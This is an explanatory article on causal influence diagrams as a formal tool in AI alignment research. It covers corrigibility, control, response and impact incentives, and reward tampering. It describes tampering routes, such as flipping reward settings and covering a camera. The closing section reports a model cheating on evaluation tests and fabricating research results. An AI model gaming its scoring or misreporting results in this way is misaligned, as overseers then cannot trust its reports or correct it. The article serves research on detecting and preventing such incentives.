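# Causal influence diagrams as a formal language for comparing alignment properties

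## Causal influence diagrams, and what it means for one property to imply another

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. It marks which variables an agent decides and which it values, and its arrows show how the variables affect one another. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend, have used these diagrams since 2019 to define safety properties precisely enough to compare them.

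The field's everyday vocabulary is much looser. People say that a system is "corrigible", that it "does not manipulate" its users, or that it "has no incentive to tamper" with its reward, and they often write as though everyone knows how these properties relate. *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses "corrigible" for agents that have no incentives to manipulate, resist or deceive their operators. The proposal takes the term from *Corrigibility* by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), which defined it mostly by what an agent does. An agent might have no incentive to mislead its operators but mislead them anyway as a side effect of something else, or it might have the incentive and never act on it. Nobody can settle whether either description of corrigibility implies the other without first writing both down as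 definitions.

### The informal definition of corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction", and they name four things this has to include:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
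4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems. Any agents it creates must be corrigible too.

Later formal definitions try to capture this list. The list is easy to confuse with a narrower one in the same paper, which gives five conditions on how the agent's utility function (the numerical score whose expected value the agent maximises) should treat a shutdown button. The utility function must reward shutting down when someone presses the button. It must not reward preventing or causing the press. It must favour building other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise it should have the agent pursue its normal goal. Repairing a broken button is on the list of four but not among these five.

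To prove a theorem, Soares and colleagues modelled a "manipulative action" as one that does worse by the agent's normal goal while lowering the chance that the programmers press the button. They acknowledged that this definition is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An agent could meet it without manipulating anyone if, for example, it spent extra effort on making a subagent corrigible and the programmers, reassured, became less likely to press the button.

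Some implications follow directly from the definitions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which does not use CIDs, defines an "interruptible" goal as a corrigible goal for which the possibility of an interruption never changes which actions are optimal, so every interruptible goal is corrigible. Most of the interesting relations between properties are not built into the definitions, and each needs a proof or a counterexample.

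### A diagram with three variables

A simple causal influence diagram of a system that chooses posts for a user's feed has three variables. The posts, $D$, are the system's decision, which is drawn as a square by convention. The clicks, $U$, are the utility it tries to maximise, drawn as a diamond. The user's opinion, $O$, is an ordinary variable, drawn as a circle. An arrow runs from $D$ to $O$ because posts can change opinions, and another runs from $O$ to $U$ because opinions affect what people click on. A third runs directly from $D$ to $U$ because some posts attract more clicks than others whatever the user's opinion.

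*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) defines one event as a cause of another if an outside intervention that changes the first would also change the second. It is a direct cause, relative to the variables in the diagram, if this remains true when all the other variables are held fixed. Missing arrows matter too. No arrow points into $D$ here, which means that the system picks its posts without knowing anything about this particular user. The graph can't have loops, so if today's clicks affect tomorrow's posts, the modeller adds new variables for tomorrow.

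Unlike other arrows, an arrow into a decision represents information the agent has when it decides. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a calorie intake to maximise a person's fitness. The right intake depends on how active the person is. The system cannot measure activity, but it receives a step count from a fitness tracker, so a dotted arrow runs from the step count to the recommendation. If the system also received an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone, the estimate would be useless to it, because it could contain no information about activity that the step count lacked. This conclusion follows from the arrows alone, without any numbers, and much of the method's appeal lies in conclusions of this kind.

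### Where the method came from

Influence diagrams were developed in decision analysis in the 1970s and 1980s to help people make better decisions. In an ordinary influence diagram, only the effects of the decisions have a causal interpretation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models extend that interpretation to every arrow, and in 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed combining influence diagrams with causal models. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes a parallel history in game theory, from Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams to recent structural causal games.

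The work on AI safety began in 2019 with the fitness-tracker paper, which applied the name "causal influence diagram" to influence diagrams whose arrows are all causal. A few months later, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) used this one notation to draw the main proposals for safe advanced AI. Two of them look alike in prose but have different diagrams. In reward modeling, an agent learns what to aim for from human feedback. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and an agent pursue the same reward, but only the human knows what it is, and the agent has to infer it from what the human does. In the reward modeling diagram, human preferences affect the reward only through the feedback data, whereas in the other diagram an arrow runs directly from the preferences to the reward.

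In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) then gave the definitions that most later work builds on. As the group explained in a summary of its research, *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, it renamed the "observation incentives" and "intervention incentives" of 2019 "value of information" and "value of control". "Causal influence diagram" remains the standard name. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) uses it and describes the analysis as descriptive, meaning that it starts from a given causal graph and works out what the agent has an incentive to do.

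### From arrows to numbers

The three-variable diagram leaves open how strongly posts affect opinions, or whether agitated users click more or less. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) fills this in. It consists of the diagram together with

- a background variable for each variable in the diagram, standing for everything the model leaves out, with a probability distribution under which the background variables are independent of one another;
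- a function for each variable except the decisions, which computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and from its own background variable.

The model doesn't specify a function for the decision because the agent supplies it. This function, the policy $\pi$, maps what the agent observes, and optionally a private source of randomness, to a choice. With a policy, every variable has a function, so the background values $\varepsilon$ determine all the others. An optimal policy maximises the expected value of $U$.

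Here is a SCIM for the feed, with invented numbers. The posts are political ($D=1$) or apolitical ($D=0$), and the user ends up agitated ($O=1$) or calm ($O=0$). Sixty per cent of users become agitated if the posts are political and stay calm if they are not. Another 20% are agitated whatever they read, and the remaining 20% are always calm. The number of clicks is $U = 4 + 5O - D$, so agitation adds five clicks and showing political posts directly removes one. Political posts leave 80% of users agitated and get $4 + 4 - 1 = 7$ clicks on average. Apolitical posts leave 20% agitated and get $4 + 1 = 5$. The optimal policy is therefore to show political posts.

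An intervention, written $do(X=x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. This differs from observing that $X=x$. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the example of a sprinkler that is on half the time and helps the grass grow. Finding the grass healthy raises the probability that the sprinkler is on to 90%, but transplanting healthy grass into the garden leaves it at 50%.

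The counterfactual $U_x$ is the value that $U$ takes after the intervention $do(X=x)$, with the background values unchanged. In the example, this means the user is the same. Suppose the system shows political posts but something forces every user to be calm. Then $U_{O=0}$ is $4 - 1 = 3$ clicks.

Many of the safety definitions also need the nested counterfactual $U_{W_d}$, which is the utility if the variable $W$ took the value it would have had under decision $d$, while everything else followed the actual policy. To calculate it, we first run the model with $do(D=d)$ and note the value $w$ that $W$ takes for this user. We then go back to the actual policy, force $W$ to be $w$, and read off $U$. In symbols, $U_{W_d}(\varepsilon) = U_w(\varepsilon)$ where $w = W_d(\varepsilon)$.

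Let $W$ be the opinion and $d$ the apolitical posts. Each user sees political posts but holds the opinion they would have had after seeing apolitical posts. Twenty per cent are agitated, and the average is $4 + 1 - 1 = 4$ clicks. That is lower than the 5 clicks from showing apolitical posts, because political posts directly reduce the average by 1 click and here they agitate no additional users. It is higher than the 3 clicks with everyone forced to be calm, because the users who are always agitated remain so. The fall from 7 to 4 measures how many clicks political posts gain by changing users' opinions.

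There is a catch, which is that no user can see political posts and apolitical posts at once. Carey calls quantities of this sort cross-world, and acknowledges the criticism that identifying them takes assumptions which no experiment could test. The example shows why. Imagine a different population in which 80% of users follow the mood of the posts and the other 20% react against it. Political posts still leave 80% agitated and apolitical posts 20%, so no trial that assigns posts to users could tell the two populations apart. Yet in the original population the posts decide the mood of 60% of the users, and in the new one they decide it for everybody. (The average of 4 clicks happens to survive the change. Claims about individual users do not.)

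### Four levels at which a property can hold

"The system has an incentive to change opinions" could be a claim about the diagram, a model, one policy, or what the system believes. *Agent Incentives* uses the first three to define a response incentive. A policy responds to a variable if, in some circumstances, intervening on that variable would change the decision. A model has a response incentive on the variable if all optimal policies respond to it. A diagram admits a response incentive if at least one model with the same arrows has one.

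A graph alone can show either that some choice of functions would produce a property or that no choice would, so it can rule a property out but can't establish that a particular model has it. Researchers determine which is true with graphical criteria, tests that use only the arrows. A criterion is sound if, whenever it rules a property out, the property is absent from every model with that graph. It is complete if it rules the property out whenever the arrows are enough to do so.

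One constructed model can be enough to prove completeness. Carey does this for the instrumental control incentive, which is present on a variable when the agent's influence on it changes expected utility under every optimal policy. The criterion is a path of arrows from the decision, through the variable, to a utility. Given any graph with such a path, let the decision be 0 or 1, let each variable along the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The agent does best by choosing 1, which makes the utility 1. If the variable in question instead took the value it would have had under a choice of 0, the utility would drop to 0. So the incentive is possible in every graph with the path, and no stricter test on the arrows could be sound.

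Some differences do not show up in the arrows. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) presents a CID of an agent with an added safety layer, but notes that the same CID is also a perfect model of the baseline agent without that layer. A follow-up, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), reports that drawing this family of safety methods as diagrams had been much harder than expected. The quality of a graph-level answer also depends on the quality of the diagram. According to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, a path should lead from one variable to another exactly when an outside change to the first could affect the second, but the modeller still has to choose how finely to split the variables.

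At the level of the model, where the functions are specified, a property usually has to hold under all optimal policies. So if political and apolitical posts earned exactly the same clicks, the model would contain no incentive to prefer either, but a system could still show political posts every day. Optimality is also an idealisation. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues admit that the agent's utility is "a kind of fiction", because a trained system with frozen parameters receives no reward and at best behaves as if it were still maximising the one it had in training. They defend the fiction as a good way to predict behaviour, but concede that it tends to hide problems such as limited rationality or inputs designed to fool the system.

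A property of a single policy describes what the agent does, whether or not that behavior is optimal. The first of the four criteria of corrigibility, tolerating shutdown, is most naturally read as a property of this kind.

**The agent's beliefs.** Carey evaluates intent in a model that reflects the agent's beliefs about the world, which may be wrong. The second criterion of corrigibility rules out *attempts* to manipulate or deceive, and whether something is an attempt seems to depend more on intent than on results.

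### Proving an implication, and refuting one

Proving that one property of a model implies another requires an argument that covers every possible model, but a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim. One such claim is that a system with no incentive to influence opinions will not influence them. To test this claim, we keep the same diagram and users and change only the function for clicks, to $U = 4 + 2D$. Political posts now get two extra clicks directly, and agitation adds none. The arrow from opinion to clicks stays in the diagram, since the function does not have to depend on opinion. We call this the post-driven model and the earlier one the opinion-driven model.

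| Average clicks | Opinion-driven model | Post-driven model |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 7 | 6 |
| Apolitical posts | 5 | 4 |
| Political posts, with the opinions apolitical posts would have left | 4 | 6 |

In the post-driven model, influencing opinion adds no value, as the two sixes show, so there is no instrumental control incentive on opinion. The optimal policy still shows political posts, and these still raise the share of agitated users from 20% to 80%, so the claim is false. An agent that is corrigible in MIRI's sense has no incentive to manipulate anyone, but it could change its operators' minds just as thoroughly by accident.

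One property implies another at the level of graphs if every graph that admits the first also admits the second. The model that has the first property need not be the model that has the second, so an implication can hold for graphs but fail for individual models. Carey proved that the instrumental control incentive and intent have the same graphical criterion, so each implies the other at the level of graphs. Intent here means influence on a variable that helps to explain, in the agent's own model of the world, why the agent chose one policy over another.

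Now suppose that the world follows the opinion-driven model, but the system believes the post-driven one, perhaps because of poor training data. It shows political posts because it expects 6 clicks from them and 4 from apolitical posts. It actually gets 7 clicks, 3 of which come from opinions it has changed. The real model has a control incentive, but the system does not intend to influence opinion, because it believes political posts would win by the same margin if opinions never moved. A second system with accurate beliefs would show the same posts, so an observer could not tell the two systems apart from their feeds alone. But the second system would intend to influence opinion, because without that effect it would expect only 4 clicks from political posts and 5 from apolitical ones.

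Negative results carry over from a graph to its models much more reliably than positive ones. If no path leads from the decision through a variable to a utility, then no model with that graph has a control incentive on the variable, whatever its functions. To rule out intent, we also need to check whether the graph describes the world or the system's beliefs about it. Suppose users' opinions have no effect on clicks, so the true graph has no arrow from opinion to clicks. A system that mistakenly believes in that arrow can still intend to change users' opinions.

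## Incentives to control, to respond and to affect: a content recommender

A recommender simpler than the feed above is enough to distinguish four incentive concepts. It shows one user either a calm post, which never shifts the user's opinion, or a stirring post, which always does. The diagram is the same as before, with the post $D$, the opinion $O$ and the click $U$. $U$ is 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise, so expected utility is the probability of a click. The table gives invented probabilities.

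| | Opinion unshifted | Opinion shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Stirring post | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The recommender can reach only two of these cells by itself, 0.30 with the calm post and 0.50 with the stirring one, so its only optimal policy is to show the stirring post. The other two cells matter because the definitions depend on what would happen if the opinion differed from the one the post would produce.

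### Control incentives

Everitt and colleagues define the instrumental control incentive with a nested counterfactual. A model has this incentive on a variable $W$, for an alternative decision $d$ and observations $pa$, if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{W_d} \mid pa] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa].$$

The right-hand side is the agent's expected utility under its optimal policy. The left-hand side is the same expectation with $W$ alone set to the value it would have had under $d$. The recommender observes nothing before it chooses, so $pa$ drops out. If $d$ is the calm post, the user sees the stirring post while holding the opinion that the calm post would have left, and clicks with probability 0.35. This differs from the 0.50 under the optimal policy, so there is a control incentive on opinion.

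The stirring post scores 0.20 higher than the calm one. Of this, 0.15 comes through its effect on the opinion, and the post would have gained the other 0.05 without that effect.

In an introductory post on the Alignment Forum, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the test as giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through $W$, and the other affects it in every other way. Here, the first would set the user's opinion and the second would choose the post on the screen. With a stirring post on the screen, the opinion copy makes the difference between 0.35 and 0.50, so that copy matters.

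The formula uses "not equal" rather than "less than" because a control incentive, according to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), concerns whether optimal policies would benefit or suffer from control over the variable. Suppose stirring posts annoy people whose opinions have shifted, so the 0.35 in the table becomes 0.60. The recommender can still choose only between 0.30 and 0.50, so the stirring post remains optimal. The control incentive also remains, because 0.60 differs from 0.50, but the word "incentive" is a little misleading here, since the shift in opinion reduces the recommender's clicks.

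An experimenter could not detect this incentive just by showing posts and counting clicks. They would see click rates of 0.30 for calm posts and 0.50 for stirring ones. They would see the same rates if the stirring post got 0.50 whatever the user's opinion, and in that case there would be no control incentive. To distinguish the two cases, the experimenter needs to change the opinion without changing the post, or to make an assumption that replaces that intervention.

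A diagram admits a control incentive on $W$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through $W$ to a utility. Both parts of the path are necessary, because the first lets the agent influence $W$ and the second lets it gain or lose utility by doing so.

To prove that the criterion is sound, suppose that there is no such path. Then either no path leads from $D$ to $W$, or no path leads from $W$ to a utility. In the first case, $W_d$ equals $W$ for all background values, so forcing $W$ to equal $W_d$ changes nothing. In the second, forcing $W$ to any value does not change utility. In both cases $U_{W_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$ for every $\varepsilon$, so the two expectations are equal and there is no incentive. The construction in the previous section, where every variable on the path copies the one before it, proves completeness.

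*MONA* (2025) applies the criterion to a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action for all the rewards that follow, whereas MONA optimises each action only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The paper's theorem states that the ordinary agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward, while the MONA agent has one only over the state its action leads to, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof shows only that the diagrams *admit* these incentives, but it does follow that the MONA agent has no control incentive over states and rewards further ahead, which is the part of the claim that matters for safety. The agent's action still affects those later states, but no path leads from them to the immediate reward or the approval, so no choice of functions could create a control incentive on them.

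### Value of control

An older concept from decision analysis is easy to mistake for the control incentive. A variable has positive value of control if the agent could do better by choosing that variable's function itself:

$$\max_{\pi} E_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g^W} E_{\pi}[U_{g^W}].$$

Here $g^W$ is the new function for $W$, which can use only the inputs that the old one had. A recommender that could set the user's opinion as well as the post could reach any cell of the original table. The best cell is 0.50, which the recommender already gets because the stirring post moves the opinion to where clicks are highest. So opinion has no value of control, although the recommender gains 0.15 by influencing it.

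In the version where unshifted users click the stirring post at a rate of 0.60, direct control of the opinion would raise the click rate from 0.50 to 0.60. The recommender could show the stirring post and keep the opinion from shifting.

An event can also have value of control without there being an instrumental control incentive on it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that value of control, the older concept, covers events an agent cannot bring about. A chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, so resignation has value of control for the program even if nothing it does could cause one. The paper introduced the control incentive, later renamed the instrumental control incentive, partly to exclude such cases.

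The weather in the Alignment Forum post's sprinkler example is another case of this kind. Mr Jones decides each morning whether to run his sprinkler. Suppose green grass is worth 10 to him, the sprinkler costs 2 to run, and it rains on half of all days (these numbers are invented). Rain makes the grass green without the sprinkler, and with neither, the grass is worth 0. The forecast is always right, so he waters only on dry days and gets $\frac{1}{2}\cdot 10 + \frac{1}{2}\cdot 8 = 9$ on average. If he could choose the weather, he would make it rain every day and get 10. The weather therefore has value of control, but it has no control incentive because the sprinkler does not affect it. Setting the weather to the value it would have had under a different sprinkler decision changes nothing, so Mr Jones still gets 9 on average.

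Until the 2021 paper, the only known graphical criterion for value of control was a directed path from $W$ to a utility. This criterion is too permissive, because some diagrams satisfy it even though controlling $W$ has no value. For example, Mr Jones also knows whether his newspaper has arrived, so an arrow runs from the newspaper to the sprinkler decision, and a path continues from there to the grass. But the newspaper gives him no usable information about the grass, so an optimal policy can ignore it, and controlling its arrival gains him nothing.

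The fix is to first delete the arrows into the decision from *nonrequisite* observations, which leaves the *minimal reduction* of the diagram. An observation is nonrequisite if the arrows alone imply that, given the decision and the agent's other observations, it is independent of every utility that the decision can affect. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram admits value of control on $W$ if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from $W$ to a utility. Their proof of soundness uses the fact that there is always an optimal policy that does not depend on the nonrequisite observations, even after a change to the function for $W$. If no path remains in the reduced diagram, changing $W$ cannot change that policy's expected utility.

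The same paper introduces the control incentive as a refinement of value of control, restricted to variables that the agent can influence. This is correct for diagrams but not for models. If a diagram has a path from the decision through $W$ to a utility, the part after $W$ cannot include an arrow into the decision, since that would make a loop, so the reduction leaves that part intact. Every diagram that admits a control incentive on $W$ therefore also admits value of control on $W$. The recommender with the original click rates, however, is a model with a control incentive on opinion but no value of control.

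### Impact incentives

A recommender could change its user's opinion without gaining or losing anything by it. Carey introduced the impact incentive to cover this. It needs three extra ingredients: a baseline policy $\pi'$, a distance $\delta$ between values of $W$, and a threshold $c > 0$. There is an incentive to impact $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$E[\delta(W^{\pi}, W^{\pi'})] > c,$$

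where $W^{\pi}$ and $W^{\pi'}$ are the values that $W$ takes under the two policies with the same background values. (As printed, the definition covers only variables that the decision cannot affect. The theorem and the examples that go with it need the opposite, so this is presumably a slip.)

Let the distance between a shifted and an unshifted opinion be 1, let $c$ be 0.5, and let the baseline be the policy that always shows the calm post. The optimal policy always shifts the opinion and the baseline never does, so the distance is 1 and the impact incentive is present. If the baseline instead always shows the stirring post, the distance is 0 and the incentive is absent. No model has an impact incentive against an optimal baseline, because the baseline is then an optimal policy at distance 0 from itself.

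The graphical criterion is that $W$ and at least one utility are downstream of the decision, though not necessarily on the same path. If the decision cannot reach $W$, no policy can change it. If the decision cannot reach any utility, every policy is as good as the baseline. When the decision reaches both, the incentive is present in a model that copies the decision's value along each path, because the agent must choose 1 to obtain the utility, which also sets $W$ to 1 instead of its baseline value of 0.

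A control incentive on $W$ for the alternative $d$ implies an impact incentive on $W$ relative to the policy that always chooses $d$. Under any optimal policy, if $U_{W_d}$ and $U$ have different expectations, they must differ for some background values $\varepsilon$ that occur with positive probability. They can differ only through the change to $W$, so $W_d(\varepsilon)$ differs from $W(\varepsilon)$. Since $W_d(\varepsilon)$ is the value of $W$ under the baseline, the distance between $W$ and its baseline value is positive for these $\varepsilon$. The distance is never negative, so its average is positive. Because every variable has finitely many values, there are finitely many optimal policies, and some threshold $c$ lies below the average distance for all of them.

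This argument works only if $d$ is the same for every optimal policy. In 2020, Carey and colleagues required only that each optimal policy have some alternative for which the inequality holds, and with that wording the implication fails. Let $D$ be 0 or 1, let $W$ copy $D$, and let $U$ be 1 if $W$ equals $D$ and 0 otherwise. Every policy earns 1, so every policy is optimal. For each policy, there is an alternative decision that would break the match if $W$ followed it instead of $D$, so there is a control incentive in the 2020 sense. There is no impact incentive, because any baseline is already optimal. The 2021 paper and the thesis don't specify how $d$ may vary, so anyone relying on the implication has to use the same $d$ for all optimal policies.

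The converse does not hold. If the user clicks on the stirring post with probability 0.50 and the calm post with probability 0.30, whatever their opinion, the recommender still shifts the opinion, but only as a side effect, as in the post-driven model of the previous section. Carey's example is a persuasive video that the user would have wanted to click on before it changed their preferences. A critique on the Alignment Forum, *counterfactual control incentives*, raised this problem with its own recommender example. In their reply, the researchers who had proposed the control incentive agreed that an agent may still influence a variable that has no control incentive.

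Each row of this table is a case worked out above. The baseline is either the calm post or leaving the sprinkler off.

| Variable and model | Control incentive | Value of control | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion, original click rates | yes | no | yes |
| Opinion, with 0.60 for stirring and unshifted | yes | yes | yes |
| Opinion, when clicks ignore it | no | no | yes |
| Weather, for Mr Jones | no | yes | no |

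At the level of models, control implies impact, and no other implication among these three properties holds. Intent, which concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy, need not coincide with any of the three.

### Response incentives and fairness

Control and impact concern what lies downstream of a decision. Response incentives concern what lies upstream. Writing $D_x(\varepsilon)$ for the decision after the intervention $do(X=x)$, a policy responds to $X$ if

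$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon) \quad \text{for some } x \text{ and } \varepsilon,$$

and $X$ has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The policy itself stays fixed during the intervention. Mr Jones has a response incentive on the weather: if something turned a dry day into a wet one, the forecast would change and he would leave the sprinkler off. He has none on the newspaper.

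A diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to the decision. This criterion is sound because, as before, some optimal policy ignores every nonrequisite observation. If all directed paths from $X$ reach the decision through such observations, changing $X$ cannot change the decision that policy makes.

To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues build a model in which the agent earns 1 for matching a hidden coin toss and loses 1 for missing it. In the simplest version, $X$ switches the agent's only source of information about the toss on or off. At its normal value of 1, the agent can work out the toss and match it every time, but when $X$ is set to 0, the agent's observations no longer depend on the toss. Its decisions then can't match every toss, so they must differ from the ones it makes when $X$ is 1. Every optimal policy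 therefore has to respond to $X$.

No variable can have both a response incentive and a control incentive for the same decision, since it would have to be both upstream and downstream of that decision. This is why larger diagrams of the recommender have separate variables for the user's original opinion and the influenced opinion. A response incentive and value of control can each occur without the other. Suppose a player wins a point for correctly guessing a coin toss. If the player can see the coin, every optimal policy responds to it, but being able to set it would add nothing because the player already always wins. If the coin is hidden, there is no response incentive because the player can't respond to it. The player then wins half the time, so being able to set the coin would raise the expected score by half a point.

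**Counterfactual fairness.** Response incentives matter most directly in the study of discrimination. A policy is *counterfactually fair* with respect to a sensitive attribute $A$, such as race, if changing the attribute would not change the probability of any decision:

$$P_{\pi}(D_{a'} = d \mid pa, a) = P_{\pi}(D = d \mid pa, a)$$

for every decision $d$, every pair of values $a$ and $a'$, and all observations $pa$ that can occur together with $a$. Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies violate this condition if and only if $A$ has a response incentive.

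If $A$ has no response incentive, then some optimal policy never changes its decision when $A$ changes, and that policy is fair. The converse, that a fair optimal policy implies no response incentive, is harder to prove because a randomised policy can be fair in its probabilities while responding to the attribute in every case. For example, a policy could accept men on heads and women on tails. Both have a 50% chance, but changing an applicant's gender would reverse the result of any given toss. The proof therefore uses a fair optimal policy to construct a deterministic one. It ranks the possible decisions in any order, and the new policy always picks the lowest-ranked decision that the old one would have made with positive probability. The new policy is still optimal, and because the old one was fair, changing the attribute does not change the new policy's choice. Hence $A$ has no response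 incentive.

The paper's example is a university that predicts applicants' grades to decide whom to admit. The predictor's inputs are each applicant's gender and high school. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, which affects the quality of their education and, in turn, their university grade. Gender affects none of these. An unfair predictor could discriminate by race or gender, since both have a path to the prediction, but only the path from race survives in the minimal reduction. Gender is nonrequisite, so the predictor has no incentive to use it, whereas high school is informative and is affected by race. A predictor trained only for accuracy may therefore have to be unfair with respect to race, but never with respect to gender.

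Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the predictor's access to the high school, which removes the response incentive on race. In their diagram, this leaves gender as the only observation. Gender carries no information about grades, so no predictor can be more accurate than one that gives everyone the same prediction. The result is fair, but the prediction is no longer of any use to the university.

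A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by observing it. This would have been a misleading test for incentivised unfairness here. In the original diagram, race has no value of information because it adds nothing about grades once the predictor knows the school, but the diagram still admits incentivised unfairness. After the change, race can have value of information, but the unfairness is no longer incentivised. Value of information would still be worth checking for, since a predictor may gain access to race indirectly, through correlations that nobody anticipated.

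**Commands.** A response incentive is a fault when the variable is race, but a requirement when the variable is a command. For example, an AI system that does not respond to its shutdown button is dangerous. Suppose the recommender's user can ask for calmer posts, and this request reveals nothing about what they will click on. The request is then like Mr Jones's newspaper, because the system observes it but can ignore it without losing clicks. The designers would want a response incentive here, but the click objective does not provide one.

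A response incentive doesn't guarantee the right response. A system that reacts to a shutdown command by disabling the button has responded in the formal sense, but the definition of obedience used for shutdown problems requires it to actually shut down. Control incentives can't be judged by their presence alone either. An autopilot should have one on the aircraft's altitude, and a recommender with none on clicks would have no reason to show people what they like. Whether an incentive is welcome depends on the variable and on what the agent does about it, and the diagram doesn't include a judgement of either. It also doesn't show how strong the incentive is. For the recommender, the criteria would yield the same result if opinion added 0.001 to the click rate instead of 0.15.

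### More than one decision

The definitions above assume that the agent makes a single decision. Carey extends the response, control and impact incentives by fixing a policy for every decision but one, which leaves a single-decision model. Whether an incentive exists can depend on the fixed policies. His example is a combination lock that opens only when the agent enters a 9 at both of two successive decisions. If the fixed policy for the first decision is to enter a 9, the agent has a control incentive on the second digit, because only another 9 will open the lock. If that policy is to enter an 8, the agent has no such incentive, because the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is.

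An incentive may therefore hold for all policies that the other decisions could follow, for all optimal policies, for at least one optimal policy, or for at least one policy, optimal or not. Each version implies the next. The incentive on the second digit holds for all optimal policies but not for all policies. The graphical criteria can still rule incentives out. If a criterion fails when one treats the other decisions as ordinary variables, none of the four versions can occur.

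Holding the other policies fixed is a strong assumption when they belong to someone else. Everitt and colleagues note in the Alignment Forum post that an adversary who knows an agent has gained information may act more cautiously, which can leave the agent worse off than it would have been without the information.

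## Reward tampering and the incentive to protect the reward function

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, but an agent can get a high reward without doing its task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) distinguishes two ways this happens. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in how its designers specified the reward. In reward tampering, it changes the process that produces the reward. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and an agent could use it to set its own score.

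Everitt and Hutter use causal influence diagrams to identify the path that creates an incentive for each kind of reward tampering, and they show how each remedy changes the diagram to remove that path. Removing the path does not establish that the agent is corrigible, because an agent with no reason to rewrite its reward function may still have a reason to stop its designers from rewriting it.

### The reward function and its inputs

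The paper's running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. A program computes the reward from two settings, which are themselves part of the grid:

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Each setting is either +1 or −1, and it flips when the agent steps on its tile. The user wants diamonds but not rocks, so the diamond setting starts at +1 and the rock setting at −1. The grid has one diamond and three rocks. Suppose all four fit in the goal area and only the final reward counts. If the agent leaves the settings alone, it can get at most 1, by delivering only the diamond. If it flips the rock setting and pushes everything in, it gets 4. The user, who still dislikes rocks, gets $1 - 3 = -2$.

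In the diagram, $S_t$ is the positions of the agent and the objects at time $t$, and $\Theta_t$ is the two settings. Both have arrows into the reward $R_t$. The action $A_1$ has arrows to $S_2$ and $\Theta_2$, so it can affect the reward in two ways. The designers intended the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, on which the agent earns reward by moving objects. The path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ is tampering, and it satisfies the graphical criterion for a control incentive on $\Theta_2$. This model does have the incentive, because the optimal policy earns 4, but the same four objects would earn −2 if the flip had not changed the settings. A standard learner lacks the incentive only in special cases, such as when the reward function already gives every state the maximum reward.

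An agent can also leave the reward function alone and tamper with its inputs. If the program counts the objects through a camera, the diagram needs two more variables. The camera's image, $O_t$, goes between $S_t$ and $R_t$, and the camera's condition, $C_t$, has an arrow into $O_t$. The agent could then tamper along the path $A_1 \to C_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$, for instance by sticking a picture of diamonds in front of the lens. The intact reward function would give the right reward for the image it received, so protecting the function would not help.

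The remedy is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the grid instead of to the image. An agent that has just covered the lens can work out that the image no longer shows the goal area, so its estimate of how many diamonds are there does not rise. It could still try to corrupt its own beliefs, so it computes all its predicted beliefs with its current world model. The diagram still has a path from the camera through the image and the belief to the reward, so the arrows alone do not rule out a control incentive. The protection depends on the agent having an accurate model of its camera.

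Current models exploit their scoring. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR estimated the length of task that the model could complete half the time at 11.3 hours if such attempts counted as failures, over 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours if they were discarded (95% interval 13 to 11,400 hours). It considers none of these figures robust. Neither example is tampering in Everitt and Hutter's sense, because the model obtained information about the tests and answers but did not change the scorer. Rewriting the hidden tests would have been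 tampering. OpenAI also acknowledges, in a passage that Research & Development World quotes, that the model fabricated research results. That would be closer to input tampering if somebody scored the model on those results.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

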